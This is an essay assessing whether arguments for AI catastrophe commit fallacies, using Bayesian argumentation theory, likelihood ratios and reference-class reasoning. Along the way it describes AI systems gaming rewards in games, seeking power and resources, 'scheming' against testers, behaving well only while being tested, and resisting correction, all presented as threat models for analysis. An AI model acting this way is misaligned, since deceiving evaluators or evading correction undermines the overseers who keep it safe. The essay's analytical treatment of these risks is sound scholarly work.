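# Are AI catastrophe arguments fallacies? An assessment with Bayesian argumentation theory

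## What the case for AI catastrophe claims, and what a fallacy is

An AI catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Some researchers and philosophers argue that advanced AI could bring one about. Critics often reply that these warnings commit a fallacy, such as a slippery slope, an appeal to authority, an argument from ignorance or a Pascal's wager, and treat that as a refutation. Bayesian argumentation theory, mainly the work of the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, gives a reason to doubt that naming a fallacy refutes the warning, because it holds that arguments of all these types can be strong or weak, depending on the probabilities involved.

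The dispute intensified sharply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Later that month, the psychologist Steven Pinker stood by his view that most "doomer" scenarios are "preposterous" in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026).

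Other critics borrow terms from logic textbooks. *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion* accuses the warnings of "Appeal to Ignorance" and equivocation, and complains that no experiment or evidence could count against them. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* objects that counting the experts who believe in the risk is a poor substitute for evidence. The same objection would apply to the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). An unsigned online list, the *AI Problems Index*, includes "slippery slope" among the logical errors it finds in talk about AI. Elliott Thornley, in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* (2026), reports that people sometimes call AI safety work a Pascal's mugging, a relative of Pascal's wager in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize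 persuades someone to hand over their wallet.

Some of this criticism goes beyond labelling. The equivocation charge, for instance, rests on two descriptions of superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The first is a system that beats every human at almost every mental task, and the second is a system smarter than humanity put together. The critic is right that these differ. The difference damages the book's argument if some step needs the stronger description and the evidence supports only the weaker one. Calling it "equivocation" doesn't establish this, so someone still has to check the argument's steps.

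### The standard case in four steps

Versions of the warning vary a good deal, but the most common one runs roughly like this:

1. People will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own.
2. Those goals may conflict with human welfare.
3. The systems may become able to prevail over people.
4. So a catastrophe is possible or, in bolder versions, likely.

This argument is close to "competent non-aligned agents", the first argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*. Linchuan Zhang's *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026) divides the case slightly differently. Zhang stresses that developers can only grow and shape these systems and cannot specify the systems' goals. Zhang draws the modest conclusion that this "can all end very badly".

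In *Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review the arguments for each step. For the first step, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that systems with goals are better at complicated real-world tasks, so developers have a motive to build them, and that training might also produce goals that nobody planned. The researcher Eric Drexler instead thinks developers can and should build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls that his main objection in January 2025 was also to this step, because an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts his objections from that time among those that come to mind first and already have published answers.

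Small-scale experiments give the second step some support. Developers rewarded one system for points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to try to win. Instead, it steered in circles, collecting points indefinitely. Another system learned to gather shields in a game with monsters, and kept gathering them after the experimenters removed the monsters. So training can leave a system with a goal its designers did not intend. Neither system's goal was dangerous, though, and there is a large jump from unintended goals in a game to goals at odds with human welfare.

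For the third step, Bales and colleagues list several ways in which AI systems might gain great power. They might be far better than people at the things that win power. There might be a great many of them, because software is easy to copy. Or people might hand them power because they are useful, as a military might give them control of its drones. The usual argument, which doesn't assume malice, is that money, resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so even a system built to prove theorems would have a use for more money and computers. People might then be in its way.

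There are objections at each point. AI Impacts notes that power takes many forms and that greater competence may not beat all the others. It adds that the argument also seems to fit corporations, which have their own goals and are more competent than any individual, yet have not ended humanity. A proponent needs to explain why AI would be different. Another objection is that humans design these systems and a catastrophe would be bad for business, so companies have strong reason to prevent one. Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle, but add that good intentions may not be enough if developers cannot foresee the misbehaviour before release.

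### Possible, likely, worth acting on

The case can end in three different claims, and people on both sides slide between them.

An argument can show that a catastrophe is possible by describing one route to it that nothing we know rules out, with only a "may" at each step. An argument that a catastrophe is likely, meaning more probable than not, must also show that each step is probable given the earlier ones, and a couple of doubtful steps can undermine the conclusion. Whether the danger is worth acting on depends on its probability, how bad the outcome would be, the drawbacks of a precaution, and how much the precaution would help.

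Many of the best-known warnings don't claim that catastrophe is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares do, and a review in Lawfare describes them as confident in their thesis, with disaster "horribly straightforward". But Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) reports that Alexander has put the probability of extinction between one in five and one in three. Hubinger's figure is above 10% for the next decade. AI Impacts gives examples of median estimates from various expert groups, ranging from 0.4% to 5%, for extinction or a similar loss of power. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control, but gives no number from him. Proving that extinction is improbable would therefore answer Yudkowsky and Soares, but not Alexander, who already thinks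 it is improbable.

Much of the argument about action concerns these lower probabilities. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to defend a particular position on the risk, yet he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (a thousandth of everyone alive). That calculation assumes the reduction, which is the hard part. Thornley argues in *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* that the mugging charge depends on the probability that one's own effort makes a difference, which a high probability of catastrophe doesn't settle. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* considers how low a probability can go before it stops mattering, and notes that people routinely insure against or prevent risks of about one in a million.

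"AI 2027" shows that someone can accept some of the three claims without accepting all of them. In one ending of this forecast, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026), a blog post about the forecast, calls the story unlikely but its basic elements individually plausible, and still supports guardrails and international effort. These positions are consistent. A story with a specific date, weapon and plot is less probable than the general claim that AI will cause some catastrophe, because every other route to catastrophe also counts towards the general claim. So even if Pinker is right that the scenarios he has in mind are preposterous (he mentions an AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips), the general claim remains open. A vivid scenario also does little to support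 that claim beyond showing that catastrophe is possible.

### Valid arguments, sound arguments and fallacies

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true when its premises are true. Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, uses the textbook example: all men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is mortal. The same argument about Martians would also be valid, because validity depends only on form. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

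The case for AI catastrophe is easy to put into valid form. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, analyses a version with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion follows from these premises, so the only disagreement is over whether they are true. The four-step version above is invalid if it concludes that catastrophe is "likely". Its second and third premises are only about what may happen, so all its premises could be true while a catastrophe remained improbable.

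A fallacy, in the traditional sense, is an argument that seems good but isn't. A formal fallacy is an error in the argument's form. Suppose someone argues that if a new AI model is dangerous, its developer will delay the release, that the developer has delayed the release, and that the model is therefore dangerous. Any argument of this form is invalid, whatever its subject. In this case, the developer might have delayed the release for another reason. Informal fallacies involve errors in content or context, such as when a key word changes meaning partway through the argument. Nearly all the fallacies that critics attribute to AI warnings are informal.

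Hahn writes that logicians historically explained what was wrong with the arguments on that list by saying that people mistook them for valid ones. But almost no everyday argument is valid. Someone who hears a car's engine running and concludes that there is a person inside is making an invalid but sensible inference. If invalidity were enough to reject an argument, we would have to reject most of science as well as slippery slope arguments.

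Hahn compares the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the argument that a drug is safe because clinical trials have found no side effects. Both are arguments from ignorance, meaning that they treat a lack of evidence against a claim as a reason to believe it. The first is very weak, but people reasonably rely on the second when they take medicine.

The arguments differ in what we would expect to see if the claim were false. If the drug were harmful, decent trials would probably have found some harm, so finding none is evidence that it is safe. That evidence is stronger after fifty trials than after one, and stronger if the trials were thorough. If nobody ran any trials, the lack of reported harm is not evidence of safety. The form of the argument is the same in each case. With ghosts, it is hard to say what a proof of their non-existence would look like,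 so we would expect to lack one whether or not ghosts existed.

One school of argumentation theory instead explains the ghost argument as an illegitimate attempt to shift the burden of proof, in which the believer, who ought to supply evidence, demands it from the doubter. Hahn thinks this reverses cause and effect. The ghost argument looks weak even to someone who reads it alone, and the drug argument does not have the same defect. Shifting the burden may well be wrong when the argument is poor, but something else must have made the argument poor.

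### A bad argument for a true claim

If a critic shows that an argument for AI catastrophe is worthless, it doesn't follow that there will be no catastrophe. Logicians call that inference the fallacy fallacy, and it fails because people often give bad arguments for true claims.

In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2026), the philosopher Michael LaBossiere suspects that the AI industry's warnings are partly a rhetorical move to frighten governments into rules that keep out new competitors, and to advertise how powerful the product is. He points out that even if the executives don't believe their own warnings, they might be telling a "true lie", because AI could still kill everyone. Their insincerity would be a good reason to give their testimony less weight, but it would not be evidence that AI is safe.

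Rejecting a bad argument should return people to the view they held before they heard it. However, if a claim's ablest advocates have had years to make their case and have produced only bad arguments, that is some evidence that no good ones exist, though how much depends on how well one knows the field. Refuting a poor objection to the four-step case also does nothing to show that the case's conclusion is true. Gowers describes the debate as layers of objections, replies, and replies to the replies, and hopes that people who dismiss the risk for first-layer reasons will see that they need answers to the replies. Someone without those answers has less reason to dismiss the risk confidently, but that is not a reason to expect extinction.

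### Belief by degrees

Bayesians give "where they stood before" a more exact meaning by treating probability as degree of belief. Zero means certainty that a claim is false, one means certainty that it is true, and most opinions about the future fall somewhere in between. To be consistent, a person's degrees of belief in a claim and in its denial must add up to one, so Hubinger, who puts the probability of extinction within the decade at more than 10%, must put the probability of its not happening at less than 90%. Such a figure expresses how strongly someone believes the claim on the evidence they have. It is not a frequency, because there is no record of past AI extinctions to count.

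A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, is used to calculate the posterior from the prior. Evaluating an argument then means asking how much it should change someone's probability, which is a separate question from what their final probability is. Suppose two people read the same report of an AI system deceiving its testers. One started out thinking a catastrophe was almost impossible, and the other thought it was as likely as not. If the report is real evidence of danger, both should become more worried, but their probabilities may still be very different without either person having reasoned badly.

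Arguments against AI catastrophe have to meet the same standard. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that he struggled "to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk for our extinction". If this is taken as a reason to think the risk negligible, it is an argument from ignorance, because it relies on a well-informed person having looked for a route to extinction and found none. As with the drug trials, the argument is only as strong as the search behind it. It would be strong if a computer scientist could be expected to spot such a route where one existed. On the other side, Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, expects AI to pass human intelligence, partly because nobody has a compelling argument for putting the ceiling at any particular point. This argument has the same form, and its strength depends on whether anyone would have noticed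 by now if a ceiling were close.

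## Measuring the strength of an argument with probability

Whether Ng's argument from ignorance is any good, or Alexander's, depends on what people would probably have noticed if the claim were false. Bayes' rule turns comparisons of this kind into arithmetic. Take a claim C and a piece of evidence e. P(C) is the prior and P(C | e) the posterior. P(e | C) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not-C) is its probability if the claim is false. Then:

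P(C | e) = P(e | C) × P(C) ÷ [P(e | C) × P(C) + P(e | not-C) × P(not-C)]

The part in square brackets is the total probability of the evidence, added up over the case where the claim is true and the case where it is false. The rule gives the share of that total that comes from the case where the claim is true.

The rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. In this form:

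posterior odds = prior odds × P(e | C) ÷ P(e | not-C)

The last part, P(e | C) divided by P(e | not-C), is the likelihood ratio. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose someone argues that training will give some far more capable systems goals that conflict with human welfare, because it gave the boat-racing and shield-gathering systems described earlier goals that nobody intended. Nobody has measured how likely the experiments were to produce these results, but assume for illustration that the probability was 80% if the conclusion is true and 20% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 4.

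A sceptic who gave the conclusion a 5% probability beforehand goes from odds of 1:19 to 4:19, or about 17%. An undecided reader who began at 50% goes from odds of 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. The evidence is equally strong for both, since it multiplies their odds by four, but only the undecided reader ends up thinking the conclusion likely.

### Force, relevance and repetition

In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) distinguish how convinced someone is after hearing an argument from how much the argument changed their belief. They call the amount of change the argument's force, and the likelihood ratio is one way to measure it. They apply this approach to the traditional list of fallacies. Kevin Korb, a computer scientist, independently took a similar approach in *Bayesian Informal Logic and Fallacy* (2004) and found more merit in the traditional fallacies than people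 generally acknowledge.

In *The rationality of informal argumentation*, Hahn and Oaksford (2007) also ran experiments on arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes. They tested whether people's judgements of strength respond to the factors that should matter on the Bayesian account, and took the results as support for extending that account to argument in general. However, Hahn wrote in 2020 that only a handful of fallacies had received a detailed probabilistic analysis.

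On this theory, evidence is relevant to a claim if the evidence is more or less probable when the claim is true than when it is false. In Hahn's example, older children have bigger feet and also read better, so a child's shoe size is evidence of how well the child reads, even though feet have no effect on reading. Relevance also depends on what else a person knows. If someone already knows the child's age, the shoe size should add almost no information about how well the child reads.

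Force also explains an old puzzle about arguments such as "God exists, because God exists". This is valid, and yet it is useless. Hahn and Oaksford's answer is that it changes nobody's belief. The listener gave the premise exactly the same probability as the conclusion, and the speaker has offered nothing to raise either. (The likelihood ratio needs some care here. If the listener could learn for certain that the premise was true, the ratio would be infinite. All they actually learn is that the speaker asserts it.)

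AI versions are easy to construct. "A superintelligence could defeat humanity, because a superintelligence is a system that could defeat anyone" has no force. Neither does "AI can't have goals of its own, because it is only a tool", if "tool" means something without goals of its own.

Some arguments are circular in a looser way, because they rely on an interpretation of the evidence that assumes the conclusion, but still have force. Hahn and Oaksford compare two arguments with this structure. In one, God exists because the Bible says so, and the Bible is God's word. In the other, electrons exist because physicists see three-centimetre tracks in a cloud chamber, and such tracks are the signature of electrons. The second argument is stronger because the tracks would be surprising if there were no electrons, whereas there are plenty of other plausible explanations for what the Bible says. We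 can also ask how surprising the evidence would be if the conclusion were false when someone argues that an AI system has its own goals because it "schemed" against its testers. Calling the behaviour "scheming" assumes that the system has goals, but the record of what it did can still be evidence of them if a system without goals would seldom behave that way.

The likelihood ratio leaves out the prior, so people with very different priors can still agree on which of two arguments is stronger. A second argument for the same conclusion, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would take the sceptic from 5% to about 7% and the undecided reader from 50% to 60%, so both should find it weaker than the argument from the games. Hahn and Oaksford point out that if the two readers rank the arguments differently, they must disagree about something other than their priors, which is how probable the evidence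 is if the claim is true or if it is false. The exception is someone whose prior is exactly zero or one, because no evidence can change that person's belief.

Tod (2026), in *Defending Classical Logic against Bayesian Measures of Argument Strength*, objects that strength seems to belong to the argument itself and not to somebody's change of belief. The likelihood ratio partly answers this objection because it doesn't vary with the prior, but it still depends on someone's judgement of how probable the evidence is. Tod proposes judging arguments both by how well they preserve truth and by how well they persuade. "Lia is smart, so Lia is smart" is strong by the first standard and weak by the second. A Bayesian can accept this here, because the dispute over AI catastrophe is mostly about whether the evidence should persuade anyone.

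### Why beliefs should follow the rule

One justification for reasoning this way is that it avoids bets that are sure to lose money. Hahn and Oaksford imagine a fight in which either A hit B or B hit A, and an observer who gives the first a probability of 60% and the second 50%. If the observer bets in line with these beliefs, they will pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if A hit B, and $5 for a ticket worth $10 if B hit A. They will then have spent $11 to collect $10 whoever threw the punch, a loss they would have avoided if their two probabilities had added up to 100%.

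Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but the inconsistency exists whether or not anyone bets. The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton thought that a claim and its denial could both be plausible on the same facts. Someone who reads a good warning about AI and then a good rebuttal may well feel that both are plausible. Hahn and Oaksford reply that such a person has conflicting evidence and must combine it into one overall judgement before drawing a conclusion.

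The other justification is that consistent beliefs are more accurate. The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The observer of the fight scores 0.41 in total if A did it (0.4² + 0.5²) and 0.61 if B did. Lowering both beliefs by five points, to 55% and 45%, makes them consistent and improves the score in both cases, to 0.405 or 0.605. Hahn cites formal results showing that people who want to minimise this kind of error should keep their beliefs consistent and revise them by Bayes' rule.

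Both justifications concern how beliefs fit together. Someone can be consistent and still start from an absurd prior, so deciding which priors are reasonable takes a separate argument. *Normative theories of argumentation* (2013) concludes that the Bayesian approach gives solid principles for judging arguments, but *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* surveys objections from philosophers of science, some of whom hold a fundamentally different view of how evidence supports a theory.

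### Four other standards, tried on one argument

Other theories of argument mostly don't use numbers. The argument from the games is a useful test for them because it is short and has an obvious weak point, the inference from a boat race to a system that could endanger people.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into parts. Here the games are the data, and the claim is that more capable systems will have goals that conflict with human welfare. A warrant connects the two, something like "what goes wrong in small trained systems also goes wrong in large ones". The warrant may have backing, such as the similarity of the training methods. There may also be a rebuttal ("unless developers find the bad goals before release") and a qualifier ("probably"). Setting the argument out this way exposes the warrant, which the speaker left unstated and on which the argument mostly depends.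 However, Toulmin's model gives no way to tell whether the warrant is any good. Hahn illustrates this with a nonsense argument that has all the parts the model requires.

Pragma-dialectics treats argument as a discussion with rules. For instance, people must be free to make claims and must defend them when challenged. A proponent who refused to explain why the games are evidence about larger systems would break these rules, and so would a critic who shouted the proponent down. According to *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, the theory holds that an argument that breaks a rule is a fallacy and shouldn't change anyone's belief.

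That seems too strict. Saying that someone makes money from warnings about AI may be a personal attack, but a paid speaker is more likely to give the warning even if there is no danger, which lowers the warning's likelihood ratio. Two people can also obey every rule and still differ greatly in the strength of their evidence. Hahn and Oaksford still see a use for the rules, because a silenced opponent may have had the best argument.

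Walton and his colleagues catalogued more than sixty common patterns of everyday argument, called schemes, with critical questions to ask about each. The argument from the games fits the "argument from sign", in which one thing indicates another. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998) gives two questions for this scheme: how strong is the correlation, and would something else account for the sign more reliably? Both are good questions here. In the boat race, for example, the developers rewarded points when they wanted a win, so the result may show only that they chose the reward carelessly. But the answers will be matters of degree, such as "fairly strong" and "perhaps", and the scheme has no rule for turning them into a degree of belief in the conclusion. The 1998 critique adds that the schemes need a justification, because a pattern of argument can be common without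 warranting its conclusions.

Hahn describes her proposal with Hornikx to combine the schemes with probability. The scheme supplies the questions, and Bayes' rule combines the answers. For example, if careless rewards explain the games well, P(e | not-C) goes up. Raising it from 20% to 50% would cut the likelihood ratio from 4 to 1.6, and the undecided reader would end at 62% instead of 80%. Hahn hopes this approach can give the schemes a sound justification, make them explicit enough for computers, and keep them useful for teaching. *Towards an empirically informed normative Bayesian scheme-based account* (2022) applies the approach to Walton's questions about experts.

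In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed ignoring the content of arguments and recording only which arguments attack which. Roughly, a set of arguments is acceptable if its members don't attack each other and together they attack every outside argument that attacks any of them. Suppose a critic objects to the argument from the games by saying that developers will find bad goals during testing, and the proponent replies that a system might behave well only while people are testing it. The reply defeats the objection, so the argument from the games is acceptable again. This method suits the layers of objections and replies in the debate that Gowers described, and it identifies which replies a critic still has to answer.

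But in Dung's basic framework, a weak reply defeats an objection as completely as a strong one, and an acceptable argument may have very little force. Some later systems attach numerical weights to arguments. As Hahn points out, these systems need a rational way to assign and combine the weights.

### The objection that the numbers are invented

Probability theory gives rules for combining probabilities, but someone has to supply the initial values, and nobody can measure them for AI catastrophe. Walton and the philosopher Robert Ennis objected more generally that numerical probabilities require more precision than people usually have.

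Hahn and Oaksford reply that people use probabilities because they are uncertain, and that the probabilities need only be as exact as the problem requires, just as the difference between 5.687 and 5.689 centimetres seldom matters when measuring length. They suggest that five values might sometimes be enough, running from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain". That scale would be too coarse for AI catastrophe, because its lowest value is 10%, and all the expert medians that AI Impacts quotes are below that. They also mention experiments in which people preferred to state probabilities in words but to receive them as numbers.

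A person can also do a sensitivity analysis, which means using a range instead of a single number and checking whether the conclusion changes within it. Suppose the likelihood ratio of the argument from the games lies between 2 and 8. The sceptic then ends with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the undecided reader with one between 67% and 89%. Neither needs a more exact ratio to judge whether the conclusion is more likely than not, because the sceptic would say yes only if the ratio were above 19, and the undecided reader would say yes to any ratio above 1. They would do better to discuss why their priors differ.

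Giving a range is a good answer to the objection that the numbers are falsely precise. It is a weaker answer to the objection that they are made up, because someone still has to choose the ends of the range. I could not defend a range of 2 to 8 any better than a single value of 4.

Hahn and Oaksford note that interval probabilities generalise the ordinary probability calculus as long as the intervals are small, but small intervals are hardest to justify on questions like this one. If the ratio could be anything from 0.5 to 20, the undecided reader could end up with a probability anywhere from 33% to 95%. Sensitivity analysis won't reveal a missing hypothesis either, because it varies only the numbers that the analyst thought to include.

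Leaving out numbers doesn't avoid the guesswork, though. Anyone who calls the argument from the games weak is guessing that the games could easily have turned out the same way even if the argument's conclusion were false. That guess is harder for others to check when it is stated in words instead of numbers.

### Learning an "if"

So far the evidence has been a plain fact, such as the result of an experiment. But much of the case for AI catastrophe consists of conditionals, such as "if AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity". *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity* (Eva and Hartmann, 2018) explains why it can be a mistake to treat a conditional as another fact.

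In their example, gold is in exactly one of four equally probable regions of a country: the north-west, north-east, south-west or south-east. "If the gold is in the west, it is in the south-west" therefore has a probability of one half. If someone tells you this probability, nothing should change, because you already knew it. But in elementary logic the conditional means "either the gold is not in the west, or it is in the south-west", which is true in three of the four regions and so has a probability of three quarters. If you lowered that to one half to match what you were told, you would wrongly double the probability of the north-west from a quarter to a half.

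Eva and Hartmann instead treat "if A, then B" as information about the probability of B given A. The listener adopts the new value for that probability and otherwise changes their beliefs as little as possible. Eva and Hartmann measure the size of this change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Other measures can give different results, and Eva and Hartmann think the choice should rest partly on experiments.

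This method shows what validity guarantees when premises are uncertain. If someone comes to accept "if A, then B" completely and also becomes more confident of A, their probability for B must rise, whatever their prior (leaving aside priors of zero and one). Invalid arguments don't guarantee this, but they can still have force. The earlier example was invalid: if a new model is dangerous, its developer will delay the release; the developer has delayed it; so the model is dangerous. Suppose a listener initially gave a 10% probability to the model's being dangerous, and thought a delay 80% likely if it was dangerous and 20% likely if it was safe. Learning both premises for certain raises the listener's probability of danger from 10% to 31%.

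But suppose the listener accepts the conditional and hears only a rumour of a delay, which raises their probability of a delay from 26% to 30%. Their probability that the model is dangerous then falls slightly, to about 9%. Accepting the conditional rules out the possibility that a dangerous model is released on time, and the rumour is too weak to offset that.

The guarantee gives limited support to the two-premise argument that Cappelen and his co-authors analyse, because it applies only to people who fully accept that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity, and many critics reject that premise.

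### Structurally weak and prior-dependent inferences

A structurally weak inference is defective whatever the claim's prior probability. The simplest example is an inference from evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. "AI can't be dangerous, because it is only mathematics" fails because a dangerous AI system would also be only mathematics. "This AI system must be dangerous, because nobody fully understands how it works" has much the same problem if nobody would fully understand a harmless system either.

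Counting evidence twice is another such defect. If the sceptic treats two reports of the same game experiments as independent evidence, they will multiply their odds by 4 twice and arrive at 46%, when the evidence justifies only 17%. The undecided reader would arrive at 94% instead of 80%. Changing the meaning of a term causes a similar error. For instance, Yudkowsky and Soares's book describes superintelligence in two ways, and evidence for the weaker description need not support the stronger one equally well.

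"Structural" here refers to the relation between the evidence and the claim, so the term is consistent with Hahn and Oaksford's view that an argument's form alone doesn't make it a fallacy. "It is only a spreadsheet, so it is harmless" has the same form as the argument about mathematics, but it is quite a sensible inference because dangerous software is rarely a spreadsheet. A critic therefore can't find structural weakness by matching an argument to a list of fallacies. The critic has to show, for example, that the evidence would have been just as likely if the claim were false, and a proponent may dispute that.

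An inference is prior-dependent if its evidence has force but makes its claim probable enough to matter only for some priors. If "probable enough" means more likely than not, the argument from the games is prior-dependent, because with the assumed ratio of 4 it reaches that threshold only for people who started above 20%. The sceptic, who ends at 17%, can fairly say that the conclusion is still improbable, but can't call the argument a fallacy on that ground. The sceptic should also give the undecided reader a reason for having started at 5%.

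## Starting probabilities for an event that has never happened

If evidence were plentiful, the sceptic wouldn't need to defend that 5%, because the starting point would soon stop mattering. Five independent experiments, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would multiply anyone's odds by 1,024, taking the sceptic from 5% to 98% and the undecided reader from 50% to 99.9%. But Hahn and Oaksford point out that many everyday arguments have neither proof nor large amounts of data behind them, so people can reasonably go on disagreeing. AI catastrophe is an extreme case, because it has never happened and nobody can rerun history to see how often it would. Much of anyone's final probability therefore comes from their prior.

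### Ignorance doesn't supply a number

Someone with no idea how AI will turn out might look for a neutral starting point in the principle of indifference, the traditional rule that possibilities get equal probabilities if you know of no relevant difference between them. Hahn and Oaksford use an urn to show that this rule can give different probabilities for the same event, even when you know exactly the same things. The urn holds white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, and half of the coloured balls are red and half blue. The chance that the first ball drawn is white is one half if the possibilities are "white" and "coloured", but one third if they are "white", "red" and "blue".

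The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose a square garden has sides between 0 and 100 metres long. If we treat all lengths as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the sides are under 50 metres. If we instead treat all areas as equally likely, the chance is 25%, because a 50-metre square has a quarter of the area of a 100-metre one.

With AI, "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would each get a probability of one half. If we split catastrophe into extinction and permanent loss of control, its share rises to two thirds. If we instead split the good futures into three, in which AI stalls, people control it, or AI and people coexist peacefully, catastrophe's share falls to one quarter.

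In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), sceptical forecasters said that an AI system could have a vast range of goals and that wiping people out would help with only a small part of that range. Worried participants said that it would be a useful step towards most goals, because people use resources and might interfere. Neither proportion is a probability, because developers don't draw goals at random from a list. The probability depends on which goals training tends to produce. One sceptic did argue from training, expecting systems trained on human data to pick up human values.

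Hahn and Oaksford reply that nobody can be neutral about everything, since an opinion about the length of the garden's sides commits you to one about its area. They add that the choice of prior need not matter with the urn, because anyone who keeps drawing balls will approach the right answer from either starting probability. Repeated observations can't correct a bad prior about extinction, so a person needs some positive reason for theirs.

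### Which past cases to compare it with

A starting probability is usually based on how often something happened in similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer, for example, might estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that choosing the class takes judgement even in this case, but that the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. With AI, the choice can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

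One way to set a starting probability is to count past technologies, none of which has ended humanity. Under Laplace's rule of succession, an event that hasn't happened in n cases has a probability of 1/(n + 2) in the next case. A hundred past technologies would therefore give the next one about a 1% chance of ending humanity. But ten would give 8% and a thousand 0.1%, and it isn't obvious how to count technologies. The rule also assumes that every underlying rate of disaster was equally likely to begin with, so it again relies on the principle of indifference.

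AI may also be too different from the rest of the reference class. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists things that have never existed, including a highly deadly technology that is cheap and easy to copy, and supply chains automated enough to run without people. The commenter concludes that people who predict a break with precedent must bear more of the burden of proof. That seems fair, but if AI does bring these things, the record of technologies without them becomes a worse guide.

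The worried participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues preferred to compare AI with a new species. The arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans reached most continents and many large mammals disappeared. This makes extinction a serious possibility once AI is far more capable than people. The comparison can overstate the risk, though, because many species have survived alongside humans, and one worried participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often extinction followed. It supports a loss of control better than it supports extinction, since gorillas survive, but mostly where people let them. The comparison is also imperfect because people design AI and can choose not to build it, while gorillas had no such control over the arrival of humans.

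Industrial accidents suggest a milder outcome, in which serious harm is fairly likely but people recover and tighten the rules. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from such accidents, we would need to know how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists can estimate this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has a similar estimate for AI accidents. A system that works to avoid correction may also be a different kind of problem from an ordinary malfunction, not just a larger one.

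Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we can't learn anything from such comparisons about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. I think this goes slightly too far, because the reference classes are evidence about different steps of the standard case. Accidents are evidence about how well institutions respond to danger, and displaced species are evidence about what happens when the more capable party has conflicting aims. Neither is evidence about how likely AI is to have conflicting aims, so using either one alone as the prior for catastrophe leaves out that step.

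### "It sounds absurd"

Many people reject the idea of an AI catastrophe because it sounds like science fiction. Christopher King tries to turn this reaction into a proper argument in *Formalizing the "AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous" argument*, although he finds the case for danger at least as strong. He imagines a sceptic, Bob, who starts by giving every arrangement of matter the same probability. Hardly any of these arrangements contain people, so Bob's first prior makes a future with people very unlikely. Bob then learns from history that the value of what people consume has risen on a fairly steady curve for about 12,000 years, through every disaster so far, and he concludes that the future will probably be good for humans too.

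Bob now meets Alice, who has an impressive theory of why AI will break the trend. Impressive theories often fail, and King's example is the Marxist prediction that capitalism would collapse. Alice also stands to gain attention or donations if Bob believes her. The science-fiction connection also counts against her because of a selection effect. Bob seldom hears about a bad idea unless something else, such as a good story, made it spread, so the ideas he has heard from fiction are worse on average than the others he has heard.

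Failed predictions of doom give the argument much of its appeal. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist Nielsen (2023), who takes the risk from AI very seriously, recalls growing up with fears about nuclear war, overpopulation, acid rain and the ozone hole, and noticing in his twenties that many of the direst predictions hadn't come true. By Laplace's rule, fifty failed predictions would give the next one about a 2% chance of coming true. However, the ozone hole is a poor example of a false alarm, because governments largely dealt with it through the Montreal Protocol. If people avert a disaster because of a warning, that doesn't show the warning was wrong.

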